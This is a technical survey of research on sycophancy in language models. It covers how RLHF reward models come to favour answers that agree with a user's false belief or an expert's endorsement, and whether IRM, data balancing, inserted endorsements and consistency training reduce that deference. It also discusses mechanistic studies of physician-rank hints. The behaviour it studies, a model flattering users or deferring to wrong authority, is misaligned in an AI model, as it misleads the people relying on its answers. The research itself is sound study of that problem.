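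Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on human preferences and then trains a policy on that model's reward. A small bias in the preferences can become a large one in the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this effect for answers that agree with a user's false belief. The mathematics applies to any property that each answer either has or lacks, so it also covers agreement with an expert named in the prompt.

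The first part of the analysis takes the reward as given. If training maximises reward while penalising departures from the original policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the ideal result is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. Suppose the original policy agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer. The share of agreeing answers rises to 54% at $\beta = 1$ and 76% at $\beta = 2$. Picking the highest-scoring of eight answers from the original policy would produce agreement 94% of the time. If the original policy agreed only 1% of the time, $\beta = 1$ would raise this to just 2.7%, so a policy that is sure of the truth is much less at risk.

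The second part traces the reward gap back to the raters. The comparisons that matter are mixed pairs, in which one answer, $y_1$, agrees with the false claim and the other, $y_0$, corrects it. A comparison between two agreeing answers says nothing about whether agreement deserves more reward than correction. Shapira and colleagues summarise the mixed pairs by their average log-odds:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

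Here $P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer, and both answers come from the original policy. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement than for correction if and only if $B(x)$ is positive. When it is higher, weak optimisation makes agreement more common. If the fit is only approximate, agreement is still sure to get the higher average reward when $B(x)$ is positive and exceeds a bound that depends on the average error on mixed pairs.

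The condition differs from a majority preference for agreement. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but $B$ is about −0.09, so the average reward favours correction, because the few strong rejections outweigh the many mild preferences. Strong optimisation can reverse this, because it depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers.

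Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions and generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples increased agreement on these prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment did not test whether an outside expert's endorsement biases rewards as often as a user's belief does.

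They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they may favour answers that share their misconceptions. Search Arena collected its votes this way. Independent raters would remove this source of bias, but they might still defer to experts.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its original level, which is one point in the example with a one-point gap. They have not tested it in training. The penalty applies only to prompts where the belief is false, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false. Applied to every endorsement, it would also discourage agreement with experts who are right.

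### Labels checked against ground truth

For questions with an answer key, a runnable program or a checkable proof, a developer can replace the rater's choice with a verified label. The endorsement then no longer directly affects the label, as in the first causal graph.

Suppose endorsements are right 80% of the time, and raters check half of the answers correctly and accept the endorsement for the rest. Their labels then agree with the endorsement 90% of the time, so an endorsement appears to multiply the odds of a correct answer by 9 when it should multiply them by 4. At a site where endorsements are right only 10% of the time, the labels would still agree with them 55% of the time. A test set labelled by the same raters would therefore hide most of the failure. Verified labels would show the true figures of 80% and 10%.

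Verified labels do not by themselves make a reward model ignore endorsements. An endorsement that is right 80% of the time does predict correctness, so ordinary training would still learn the factor of 4. With verified labels, however, the learned weight reflects the experts' reliability instead of the raters' deference. IRM can then reject the endorsement if its other conditions hold.

Where no answer key exists, a developer could hide endorsements from the raters and restore them before training. The raters' choices then cannot depend on the endorsements, though the two may still be correlated through content. Hou and colleagues suggest less drastic measures: clear rubrics for citations, tools that help raters read the cited passages, and access to the sources for model judges. Hiding endorsements makes ratings less reliable on the questions where experts are most useful, because a rater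 who cannot follow a proof and is not told that a mathematician has checked it can only guess.

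## Does balanced sampling meet either set of conditions?

Balanced sampling does not meet IRM's conditions. IRM excludes a cue whose reliability differs between environments, but a balanced cue is right half the time in every environment. Balancing is meant to make the cue uninformative, in which case the best predictor gives it no weight and ordinary training should not teach the model to use it. Endorsements that a developer inserts at random can meet the conditions for this, but natural endorsements resampled to be right half the time usually do not.

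### IRM with a balanced cue

In the running example, suppose the endorsement agrees with correctness 50% of the time in both environments, while content still agrees with correctness 75% of the time. When content points to "correct", the answer now has a 75% chance of being correct, regardless of the endorsement or the environment.

Balanced sampling makes the two environments identical, so all 15 ways of merging the four inputs satisfy IRM's constraint. These include keeping content alone, content together with the endorsement, and even the endorsement alone, which passes because it predicts 50% everywhere. With reliabilities of 80% and 90%, only three representations satisfied the constraint.

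The training loss therefore determines the choice. The lowest possible loss is 0.56, and only the score $1.10c$ achieves it. A representation that retains the endorsement can still produce this score if the endorsement is given a weight of zero. ERM finds the same score, and so does IRMv1. Because the environments are identical, the score with the lowest pooled loss also has the lowest loss in each environment, so its IRMv1 penalty is zero at every $\lambda$.

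A cue that is 85% reliable in both environments also passes the constraint, but both methods give it a weight of 1.73. Zhou and colleagues' theorem, that a constant link makes the invariant features impossible to identify, covers both this case and the 50% case. The constant link does no harm at 50%, because the best predictor is the same with or without the cue.

### Balance that exists only in the pooled data

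Now let the endorsement be 80% reliable in one environment and 20% in the other. In the pooled data it is right half the time, so ERM gives it no weight. IRM excludes it because a favourable endorsement has an 80% chance of being correct in one environment and a 20% chance in the other. Both methods give $1.10c$. The difference between the environments is six times as large as with reliabilities of 80% and 90%, so by the scaling rule of Zhou and colleagues, IRM needs one thirty-sixth of the data to detect it.

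The methods stop agreeing if the text reveals which environment an answer came from. A large network can then learn $1.10c + 1.39a$ for the first environment and $1.10c - 1.39a$ for the second. This lowers the loss from 0.56 to 0.42 and raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, so ERM selects it. IRM does too, because site-specific scores like these satisfy its constraint. At a new site where endorsements are 10% reliable, the model's accuracy is 10% if the writing resembles the first environment's and 90% if it resembles the second's.

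| Reliability in the two environments | Does IRM's constraint exclude the endorsement? | ERM's weight on it | Best weights if the text reveals the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | yes | 1.73 | 1.39 and 2.20 |
| 85% and 85% | no | 1.73 | 1.73 in both |
| 80% and 20% | yes | 0 | 1.39 and −1.39 |
| 50% and 50% | no | 0 | 0 in both |

A developer who balances the endorsement within each source does not have to worry about whether the model recognises the source.

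### The conditions for balance to work

The theory of balancing starts from a setting in which a label $Y$ and a cue $A$ are correlated but neither causes the other, like a bird's type and the background of its photograph. The label affects the input only through certain features $C$, which a model could in principle extract from the input. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) studied this setting, mainly with images, in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. They proved that if the cue and the label are independent in the training data, the best predictor uses only $C$, and its average loss stays the same however strongly the cue and label are correlated in later data.

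Where the training data do contain a correlation, they remove it by giving each example the weight

$$u(y,a) = \frac{P(Y=y)\,P(A=a)}{P(Y=y,\,A=a)}$$

In the pooled running example, where the endorsement is right 85% of the time, answers with a right endorsement get a weight of $0.25/0.425 \approx 0.59$ and answers with a wrong one get $0.25/0.075 \approx 3.33$. The method needs examples of every combination of label and cue, so if experts never endorsed a wrong answer, there would be no such cases to weight.

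*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) assumes the same causal graph. In its method, a language model rewrites the cue in a text and leaves the rest unchanged. Like balancing, this method requires the developer to know what the cue is.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, extended the result to other causal graphs. Let $X$ be the whole text, $C$ its content features and $Q$ the distribution of the balanced data. The best predictor on $Q$ ignores the cue and remains the best when the cue's reliability changes, provided that

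$$\mathbb{E}_Q[Y \mid X] = \mathbb{E}_Q[Y \mid C] \qquad\text{and}\qquad C \perp_Q A \mid Y$$

The equation on the left means that content is a sufficient statistic for the label. The independence on the right means that, among correct answers, content has the same distribution whether the endorsement is favourable or unfavourable, and likewise among wrong answers.

Sufficiency makes the best predictor a function of content alone. Independence then fixes how content relates to the label, whatever happens to the endorsements. For any new reliability, described by a distribution $P'$,

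$$P'(C \mid Y) = \sum_{a} Q(C \mid Y, A=a)\,P'(A=a \mid Y) = Q(C \mid Y)$$

so the predictor's average loss does not change. The running example meets both conditions because the errors of content and endorsement are independent.

The guarantee holds when the overall reliability of endorsements rises or falls, but only if the distribution of texts for each combination of label and endorsement stays the same.

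### One success and three failures

Schrouff and colleagues tested balancing on four tasks with different causal graphs. In three, the model had to classify handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9, and the cue was a band of red or blue noise at the top of the image. In the fourth, it had to predict whether readers had voted an Amazon review helpful, and the cue was a meaningless suffix on common words, as in "thexxxx" or "theyyyy".

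| Task | Training data | Accuracy, test data like training | Accuracy, link between cue and label removed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | colour linked to label | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits | balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews | equal classes, suffix linked to label | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews | balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits with a second cue | balanced for colour only | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
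| Digits, colour partly set by the label | balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

The paper defines the groups in the last column by the cue alone. That cannot be right, since a group with 0% accuracy that made up half the test set would limit overall accuracy to 50%. The figures are probably for combinations of cue and label.

Balancing worked on the plain digits, which satisfy both conditions. A separate classifier recovered the colour from the unbalanced model's internal representation 99.6% of the time, but only 48.6% of the time from the balanced model's, which is no better than chance.

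On the reviews, balancing made accuracy stable but low. A review's text is a cause of its votes, and a hidden variable affected both the suffix and the label. Schrouff and colleagues describe the drop from 65.8% to 57.4% as a large loss from balancing, but this overstates the loss because the higher figure includes accuracy gained from the shortcut. When the link between suffix and label was removed, the balanced model did better. Stronger evidence that balancing reduces accuracy is that models they trained on unbalanced data, with a penalty on any dependence between the prediction and the suffix, were more accurate overall than balanced models with a similar penalty.

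The second cue was a green cross on the left or right of the image, and its position was also linked to the label. Balancing the colour didn't remove this link, so the cross's position still predicted the label, and the model used it.

In the last task, the developer balanced a hidden variable, but the visible colour depended on both that variable and the label. The equivalent for endorsements would be a dataset in which half of the writers habitually cite experts, whether or not they are right. Every correct answer contains a citation, while a wrong answer contains one only if its writer has the habit. The habit is unrelated to correctness, so the data look balanced. Yet two-thirds of the answers with a citation are correct, and all of the answers without one are wrong. The developer should have balanced the citations in the answers instead of the habit.

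### Where preference judging belongs

Suppose the labels record verified correctness, and an expert endorses the answers that seem correct. As with the reviews, the content is a cause of the label, but both conditions for balancing can still hold if the expert responds only to correctness. They fail if the expert also responds to something else in the answer. For example, if the expert likes clear writing or makes fewer mistakes on easy questions, endorsement is linked to content even among correct answers.

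The conditions also fail if raters defer to endorsements. Take the earlier raters, who approve answers with log-odds $1.10c + 0.80a$, and suppose that content and endorsement are favourable half the time each, independently. Raters approve 65% of answers with a favourable endorsement and 35% of the others. Reweighting removes this difference by subtracting $\ln(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.61$ from the weight on the endorsement, so the best score on the balanced data is

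$$1.10c + 0.19a$$

The endorsement still affects approval, although it no longer predicts approval on its own. Balancing has created a correlation between content and endorsement, which were independent before. In the weighted data, 43% of the answers with a favourable endorsement have favourable content, compared with 57% of the others. The weaker content of the endorsed answers offsets the raters' deference, so both groups have the same overall approval rate.

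Because of this correlation, Schrouff and colleagues warn against combining balancing with a penalty on dependence between the prediction and the cue. In this example's original data, a score based on content alone is independent of the endorsement, so the penalty would not affect it. After balancing, the same penalty would push the model to rely less on content.

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) drew the distinction by whether changing the feature would change the label. Replacing a director's name in a film review leaves its sentiment unchanged, but deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. They trained a language model on balanced data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding exclamation marks, which are irrelevant to the task, made little difference to its accuracy. But a model trained on sentence pairs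 that shared most of their words did badly on pairs that shared few, even though word overlap did not predict the label in the training data.

With verified labels, endorsements are like the exclamation marks, because removing one does not change whether the answer is right. With deferential raters, they are more like "not". In the example above, reversing an endorsement lowers the approval rate of an answer with favourable content from 87% to 57%. Eisenstein (2022) observes in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the label can often be treated either as a cause of the text, because the writer had it in mind, or as an effect, because an annotator had to read the text first. The second description clearly fits human preference labels better.

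Ordinary preference data therefore have the same problem as the reviews, and probably the other two problems as well. Length and formatting also predict preferences, so balancing endorsements leaves the model with other cues, some of which tend to accompany endorsements. Genuine endorsements may also be more specific than false ones, in which case the model can predict the label from their wording even when their number is balanced.

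### Balanced overall but not within each topic

Suppose half of the training answers are about medicine, where endorsements are right 90% of the time, and half are about investments, where endorsements are right only 10% of the time because people attach them mainly to scams. Half of the answers on each topic are correct. Overall, endorsements are right half the time, and every combination of label and endorsement makes up a quarter of the data. The balancing weights are therefore all 1, so reweighting changes nothing.

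But the endorsement and the topic together predict the label very well. Write $t = +1$ for medicine and $t = -1$ for investments. The best score is

$$1.10c + 2.20\,a\,t$$

which always follows medical endorsements and always contradicts investment ones. It is right 90% of the time in training. If medical endorsements later become 10% reliable, its accuracy on medicine falls to 10%.

A common test, which compares accuracy when endorsements are right and when they are wrong, would miss this. Most right endorsements are about medicine, where the model follows them, and most wrong ones are about investments, where it contradicts them. On test data with the same mix, the model is therefore 90% accurate in both cases. It appears to ignore endorsements, although reversing any endorsement would reverse its verdict. Separating the results by topic would reveal the problem, since accuracy on medicine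 is 100% with right endorsements and 0% with wrong ones.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, made the general point that a cue can be independent of the label overall but not once the rest of the input is known:

$$A \perp Y \quad\text{does not imply}\quad A \perp Y \mid X_0$$

where $X_0$ is the rest of the input. In one of their examples, a measurement equals the label plus the cue, with some noise. As long as the cue is unrelated to the label, a high measurement indicates a high label. If the cue later averages minus two times the label, the same measurement points the wrong way.

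Their remedy, Nuisance-Randomized Distillation, first balances the data and then penalises the model's representation if, combined with the label, it contains information about the cue. On chest X-rays from two hospital datasets, it raised accuracy from 37% to 61% when the link between dataset and diagnosis was reversed in testing. It would not solve the topic example if the developer named only the endorsement as the cue. The product $a\,t$ is favourable half the time whichever way the endorsement points, so it contains no information about the endorsement alone and is not penalised. The developer would have to name the endorsement and the topic jointly as the cue.

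Other combinations can cause the same problem. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with each label, yet a model can get every phrase right by memorising pairs of words. It would then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs as well would remove the pattern that the model is supposed to learn.

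A developer could balance right and wrong endorsements within each topic, then within each kind of endorser and each level of difficulty. Twenty topics, ten kinds of endorser and three levels of difficulty already make 600 combinations, and each needs both right and wrong endorsements. Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable, since models need default assumptions when the context is incomplete. An expert's opinion could be one such default.

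### Inserting endorsements instead of resampling them

A developer can avoid the search for combinations by inserting the endorsements. For each question with a known answer, the developer tosses a coin to decide whether the endorsement supports the right answer or a wrong one. The coin toss does not depend on topic, difficulty or style, so the endorsement is independent of the label given everything in the original text. Inserted endorsements are right about half the time in medicine and in investments. Both conditions of Schrouff and colleagues then hold, with the entire original text as the content.

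Resampling only changes how often existing examples appear. To fix the topic example, a developer would have to calculate weights separately for each topic. In medicine, answers with a correct endorsement would get a weight of 0.56 and those with an incorrect one a weight of 5. Estimates from these weights are about as precise as those from an unweighted sample 36% as large. The weights correct for topic, but not for other attributes the developer has not considered.

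The strongest design uses each question twice. For a preference pair, the endorsement appears once in the preferred answer and once in the rejected one. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gaps between the preferred and the rejected answer's scores in the two versions, and let $\ell(g) = -\log\sigma(g)$ be the Bradley-Terry loss. Because this loss is convex,

$$\frac{\ell(g_1)+\ell(g_2)}{2} \;\ge\; \ell\!\left(\frac{g_1+g_2}{2}\right)$$

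A reward model that gave each answer the average of its scores with and without the endorsement would have a gap of $(g_1+g_2)/2$ in both versions. So for every reward model that uses the endorsement, there is one that ignores it and has a training loss at least as low.

This argument applies to each pair separately, so it does not depend on the sample size or the mix of topics. The two sides are equal only when $g_1 = g_2$, so the model can still rely on endorsements in one way, where an endorsement raises the reward of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones by the same amount.

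Epistemic Independence Training also inserts its cues. If it assigns them at random and uses each question once, right and wrong cues are only approximately balanced within a subject. With 4,637 questions in four subjects, the share of right cues in an average-sized subject would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

Random insertion has practical limits:

- Someone has to fix the labels before the endorsements go in, because raters who saw them might defer to them.
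- The wording must not depend on whether the endorsement is right. A language model that writes a separate endorsement for each answer may produce more convincing reasons for correct ones.
- Natural endorsements already in the text keep their original reliability. If the inserted ones follow a recognisable template, a model can ignore the template and still trust the rest.

A developer could also create the variation IRM needs by inserting endorsements, for example making them 80% reliable in a random half of the data and 20% reliable in the other half. But the pooled data would then be balanced, and the original text would not indicate which half an answer belonged to, so ordinary training would reach the same score without IRM's penalty. IRM is therefore most useful for natural endorsements, whose reliability the developer cannot set.

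### Exposure and label balance

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, give two criteria that connect IRM with balanced sampling. They study versions of IRM for data without environment labels, in which an algorithm divides the training examples into groups and looks for features that predict equally well in each. They assume that content and spurious features are independent given the label.

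Their "falsity exposure" criterion concerns every function $h$ of the spurious features $S$. If the link between $h(S)$ and the label is the same in all groups, then $h(S)$ must contain no information about the label:

$$P(Y \mid h(S), g) = P(Y \mid h(S), g') \ \text{ for all groups } g, g' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(Y \mid h(S)) = P(Y)$$

Chen and colleagues proved that if some $h$ violates this, the best invariant predictor uses it along with content.

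A spurious pattern is therefore harmless if its reliability varies between groups or if it is uninformative. Endorsements that are 80% reliable in one group and 90% reliable in another meet this criterion because their reliability varies, and endorsements that are 50% reliable in every group meet it because they are uninformative. Endorsements that are 85% reliable in every group violate it. The product of endorsement and topic also violates it if both topics occur in each group and the model may use the topic. Endorsements that are 80% reliable in one group and 20% reliable in another violate it if the model can tell the groups apart, because the model can then reverse the endorsement in one group and get a signal that is 80% reliable in both.

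The "label balance" criterion requires every group to have the same proportion of each label. Suppose the content signal is equally reliable at two sites, but half of the answers are correct at the first and 80% at the second. When the signal is favourable, an answer has a 75% chance of being correct at the first site and a 92% chance at the second, so a predictor that uses only content violates IRM's constraint. Preference pairs avoid this problem if the developer randomises which answer comes first, because the first answer then wins half the time at every site.

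An earlier method splits the data into examples where an ordinary model's shortcut works and examples where it fails. Chen and colleagues proved that when the data contain two cues of different reliability, this split exposes the stronger cue but leaves the model using the weaker one. To test exposure, they gave handwritten digits two such cues, a colour and a patch. IRM on the earlier method's groups reached 50.6% accuracy on shifted data, the same as ERM, while IRM on groups that met both criteria more closely reached 62.5%, out of a possible 75%. Preference data often contain authority and consensus cues together, so groups based on whether the expert was right could leave the model relying on the majority.

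The paper's own method, SCILL, balances the cue within groups. It forms groups in which the spurious features are roughly unrelated to the label, then reweights the examples to equalise the label proportions. Under the paper's assumptions, perfect groups would make the cue and the label independent across the whole weighted dataset, so the ideal solution for ordinary training on those data would also be to predict from content. In theory, the invariance penalty would then be unnecessary.

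### Why training can miss the ideal predictor

These results describe the best possible predictor, which a real training run may not find. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a case in which one input always equals the label, so the ideal predictor needs nothing else. A second input, the shortcut, agrees with the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large, and another 298 inputs are noise. After training on 1,000 examples, a linear model had 100% accuracy on the training data but less than 40% when the researchers reversed the shortcut.

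This happens because, among solutions that all fit the data, gradient training tends towards the one with the smallest weights that still classifies every example correctly by a set margin. A tiny weight on the large input is enough to classify 90% of the examples, and the model can memorise the exceptions from their noise. A prominent endorsement may likewise be a stronger signal than a subtle error in a proof.

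Balanced data should make this shortcut much less useful, because half of the examples would be exceptions. The theorem of Puli and colleagues requires exceptions to make up less than a tenth of the data, so it does not show that balanced training fails. They also propose loss functions that rise again once an example's margin passes a threshold, which discourages the model from scoring easy cases with ever larger margins. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such threshold, so it keeps falling as the margin grows on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

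Experiments with balanced images are fairly encouraging. When Makar and colleagues trained bird classifiers on photographs with balanced backgrounds, every method they tried, including ordinary training, coped with changes in which backgrounds appeared with which birds.

Reweighting unbalanced data worked less well. Models learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from data in which a patient's sex matched the diagnosis 90% of the time, then faced test data in which sex did not predict the diagnosis. The chance that a model scored a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it was 0.62 with ordinary training, 0.69 with reweighting, and 0.75 with reweighting plus a penalty on differences between the representations of men and women.

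Reweighting loses precision because it relies heavily on a few examples. In the pooled running example, the weights of 0.59 and 3.33 make the data about as informative as an unweighted sample 51% of their size. If endorsements were right 99% of the time, the figure would be 4%.

The quality of the model's representation also matters. Schrouff and colleagues trained an image model to detect blond hair in celebrity photographs, where gender was the cue. On a balanced test set, balancing the training data raised accuracy on the worst group from 31.4% to 67.4%, and starting from a pretrained model raised it to 72.6%. They suspect that another confounder caused the large remaining gap between this and the overall accuracy of 87.4%.

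They also note that balancing alone cannot separate the cue from the content inside the network. Reward models often have a linear final layer, which can discard the cue only if the representation encodes it in separate directions from the content. Mammen and colleagues' experiments suggest that language models represent expert titles and expert prose partly along the same direction. Even with perfectly balanced endorsements, a reward model may therefore need to change its deeper layers to stop using the title without losing its ability to recognise expert reasoning.

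## Do trained models ignore the cue, discount it or oppose it?

In the running example's score, $uc + va$, a reward model that ignores endorsements has $v = 0$. A model that discounts them has a positive $v$ that is smaller than before training, and a model that opposes them has a negative $v$. A test that attaches endorsements only to wrong answers can't distinguish these outcomes, because a model that opposes endorsements also scores well on it.

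Several recent experiments also used correct cues, moved the cue or reworded it. They trained policies, and most of their cues were users' opinions, so their results apply to reward models and outside authorities only by inference.

### Training a policy to disregard a suggestion

Consistency training teaches a policy to give the same answer with and without a cue. In October 2026, Gupta, Zhang and Jin compared four versions on the same data in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*:

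- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) gives the model prompts with a cue and has it imitate its own answers to the same prompts without one.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) pulls the model's internal activations on the cued prompt towards those on the uncued prompt.
- Attention consistency training (AttCT) does the same for attention patterns, which set how much the model draws on each word.
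- Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning to make the cued option equally common with and without the cue.

For RMCT, let $\hat p$ be the share of sampled answers that pick the cued option when the cue is present, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share without it. Each sampled answer earns

$$-(\hat p - p_{\text{ref}})(y - \hat p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer picks the cued option and 0 otherwise. If the cue raises the share from 30% to 70%, an answer that follows it earns −0.12 and any other answer earns 0.28. If the share drops below 30%, the signs reverse, so this reward also discourages opposing the cue.

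The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B". The suggestion was correct for 239 questions and wrong for the other 80%.

This therefore does not test balanced sampling. None of the four objectives uses the correct answer, since each compares the model only with itself. The rule that a cue should be right half the time also assumes that each question has two options. Most of these questions have four, so a random suggestion would be right a quarter of the time, and a cue that was right half the time would be worth following.

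All four methods reduced the harm from the kind of cue used in training. On questions that Gemma answered correctly without a cue, it switched to a wrong suggested answer 49% of the time before training and between 9% (RMCT) and 26% (AttCT) of the time afterwards. For Llama, the rate fell from 56% to between 4% (RMCT) and 35% (BCT).

Five other kinds of cue, such as an earlier answer planted in the conversation, lost less influence. The rate at which Llama followed them stayed at 42% on average after BCT. BCT also made both models more likely to accept a misleading argument, and Llama's rate rose from 51% to 74%.

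Some of Gemma's improvement did not depend on training with cues. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the models on their own answers to prompts without cues. This lowered Gemma's rate from 49% to 24%, two-thirds of the reduction that BCT produced, but raised Llama's slightly.

### Correct suggestions lose their influence too

To compare right and wrong cues fairly, Gupta and colleagues used questions that a model got wrong both before and after training when it saw no cue. They suggested either the correct option or another wrong one, placing the cue before the answer options. The table shows how often the model switched to the suggested option.

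| Model and method | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The researchers count this as a failure because they want a model to keep following correct suggestions. For a developer who wants the cue to have no effect, this is the intended result, since a model that ignores suggestions can't benefit from good ones.

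However, the models did not ignore the cue completely. The suggested option was never the one the model chose without a cue, so a model that ignored suggestions would score close to 0% in both columns. The trained models still scored 4% to 24%, which is better described as heavy discounting.

These figures would not show whether a model had learned to oppose suggestions. Such a model would abandon its own answer when somebody endorsed it, and the study's measures of cue following exclude those cases. The test questions did include correct cues on questions the models already answered correctly, so the same data could probably show whether the models oppose suggestions.

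### Moving the cue

In training, the cue always came before the question. The next table shows how much of the models' tendency to follow wrong cues disappeared for each of four cue positions. A negative number means the cue became more influential.

| Model and method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1% | 88.5% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
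| Gemma, ACT | 92.0% | 79.1% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2% | 78.4% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4% | 91.8% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

Only RMCT on Llama held up well when the cue came after the options. Gemma's RMCT results look better than they are, because training left it answering D on more than half of the uncued test questions, and a model that tends to answer D won't follow most cues to another letter. On a stricter count that allows for this, RMCT removed only 18% of Gemma's cue following when the cue came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end.

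The greater initial strength of cues near the end of the prompt does not explain why ACT reduced their influence less. Among cues that the untrained Llama followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of the effect of those placed before the options and 17% of the effect of those placed after them. Wording mattered less than position. When placed before the options, three new phrasings lost roughly as much influence as three from the family used in training.

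These models have therefore learned to ignore suggestions in one part of the prompt. But an authority cue can appear anywhere in an answer, and training a policy for high scores could lead it to put cues in places that the reward model's training didn't cover.

Varying the cue's position in training helps. When Gupta and colleagues spread BCT's cues over all four positions, the reduction for cues at the end of the prompt rose from 18% to 93% for Gemma and from −21% to 55% for Llama. But the reduction for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38% for Llama, and Gemma's accuracy without a cue was 37%, down from 45% before any training.

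### The route from the cue to the answer

A model could stop following a cue because it no longer has the mechanism for doing so, or because less of the cue's influence reaches the answer. Gupta and colleagues examined a few attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some of these heads detect the suggested letter, and others pass its influence on to the answer.

Resetting these heads to their values from the uncued prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the cue-induced errors that remained after training. In the untrained models, it corrected 82% of Gemma's errors and 65% of Llama's. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The route through these heads therefore still exists after training. The test covers only errors that survived training, so it cannot show how active the heads are on questions that training fixed.

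For ACT and AttCT, copying the trained model's attention weights into the untrained model for just one block of layers below the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrections. Copying the weights for the layers above it reproduced no more than 8%. Training therefore seems mainly to weaken the signal before it reaches these heads, which fits discounting better than removal.

If training only weakens a signal, later training may strengthen it again. After 125 steps of harmless instruction training, the share of wrong suggestions that the ACT version of Llama accepted rose from 24% to 43%. Llama without consistency training also became more suggestible, so most of the rise is not specific to consistency training. But a reward model that passes a test for authority cues should still be retested after each update.

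In Llama, this circuit lies in layers 15 to 18. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (July 2026), Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen found a related effect at layer 17 of the same model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B questions from MedQA, followed by a hint that a person of a certain rank believed a wrong answer.

All three models responded to rank. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma, and the drop was smaller at each lower rank, down to a first-year student. The order of the ranks is more reliable than these percentages. The paper describes the questions as ones the models answered correctly without a hint, but gives their accuracy without a hint as roughly 60% instead of 100%. In the earlier study by Mammen and colleagues, a physician's wrong endorsement lowered Llama's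 accuracy on MedQA by only 4.5 points.

The researchers estimated each model's preferred option at every layer. The hint made little difference until layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. From those layers on, the models preferred the physician's option to the correct one, but hints from lower ranks did not cause this switch.

Joswin and colleagues also trained small classifiers on prompts without hints to read the correct option from a model's activations. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the later layers, below the 25% expected by chance. They conclude that the hint erases the correct answer from the model.

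That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. When a model is right, the correct option is also the one it is about to give, so the classifiers may have learned to detect the upcoming answer instead of the correct one. Their low accuracy would then show only that the model is about to repeat the hint. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites several studies in which the correct answer is often still represented inside a sycophantic model.

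The study also reports interventions that failed to isolate or undo the effect. For each question, the researchers calculated how the physician's hint changed the activations. Adding that change to the same question without a hint switched 63% to 82% of answers to the hinted option, but adding the average change over all questions switched no more than 7%. They infer that there is no general "trust the expert" direction to remove. But the average may have failed simply because the hints named different letters and their effects cancelled out. Mammen and colleagues did recover some accuracy by removing an averaged direction for expert style.

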